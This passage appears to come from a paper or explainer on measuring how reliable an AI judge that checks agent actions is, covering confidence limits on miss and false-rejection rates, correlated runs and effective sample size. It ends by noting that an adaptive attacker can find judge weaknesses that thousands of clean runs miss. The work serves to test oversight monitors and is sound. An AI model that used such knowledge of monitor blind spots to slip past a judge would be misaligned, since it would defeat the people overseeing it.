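The 3.6% upper limit for Mohammadi's step-checking judge comes from the two-sided interval, and the one-sided limit for the same 100 clean runs is 3.0%. In *AgentAbstain*, the judge missed none of the roughly 64 responses in which an agent declined to act, but its true miss rate could be as high as 5.6%.

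Ruling out a false rejection rate of 0.1% is useful because goal checks run on many harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is bad and the judge catches 90% of those, more than half of its alarms would be false at that rate. If the judge makes one false rejection during the test, the number of runs required rises to about 4,700 in total for the one-sided limit and 5,600 for the two-sided interval.

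The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Gan and colleagues point out that several attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If each task has $m$ runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a tester collects 3,000 clean runs by having agents attempt 100 tasks 30 times each, and the judge's errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.25, the sample gives about as much information as 364 independent runs. If the judge makes no errors, the one-sided upper limit on its error rate is then 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs. The tester would do better to use more tasks and fewer attempts at each.

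These limits apply only to runs like the ones in the sample. An attacker searches for inputs that make the judge fail, so thousands of ordinary runs without an error can't rule out a weakness that an adaptive attacker would find in 15 attempts.
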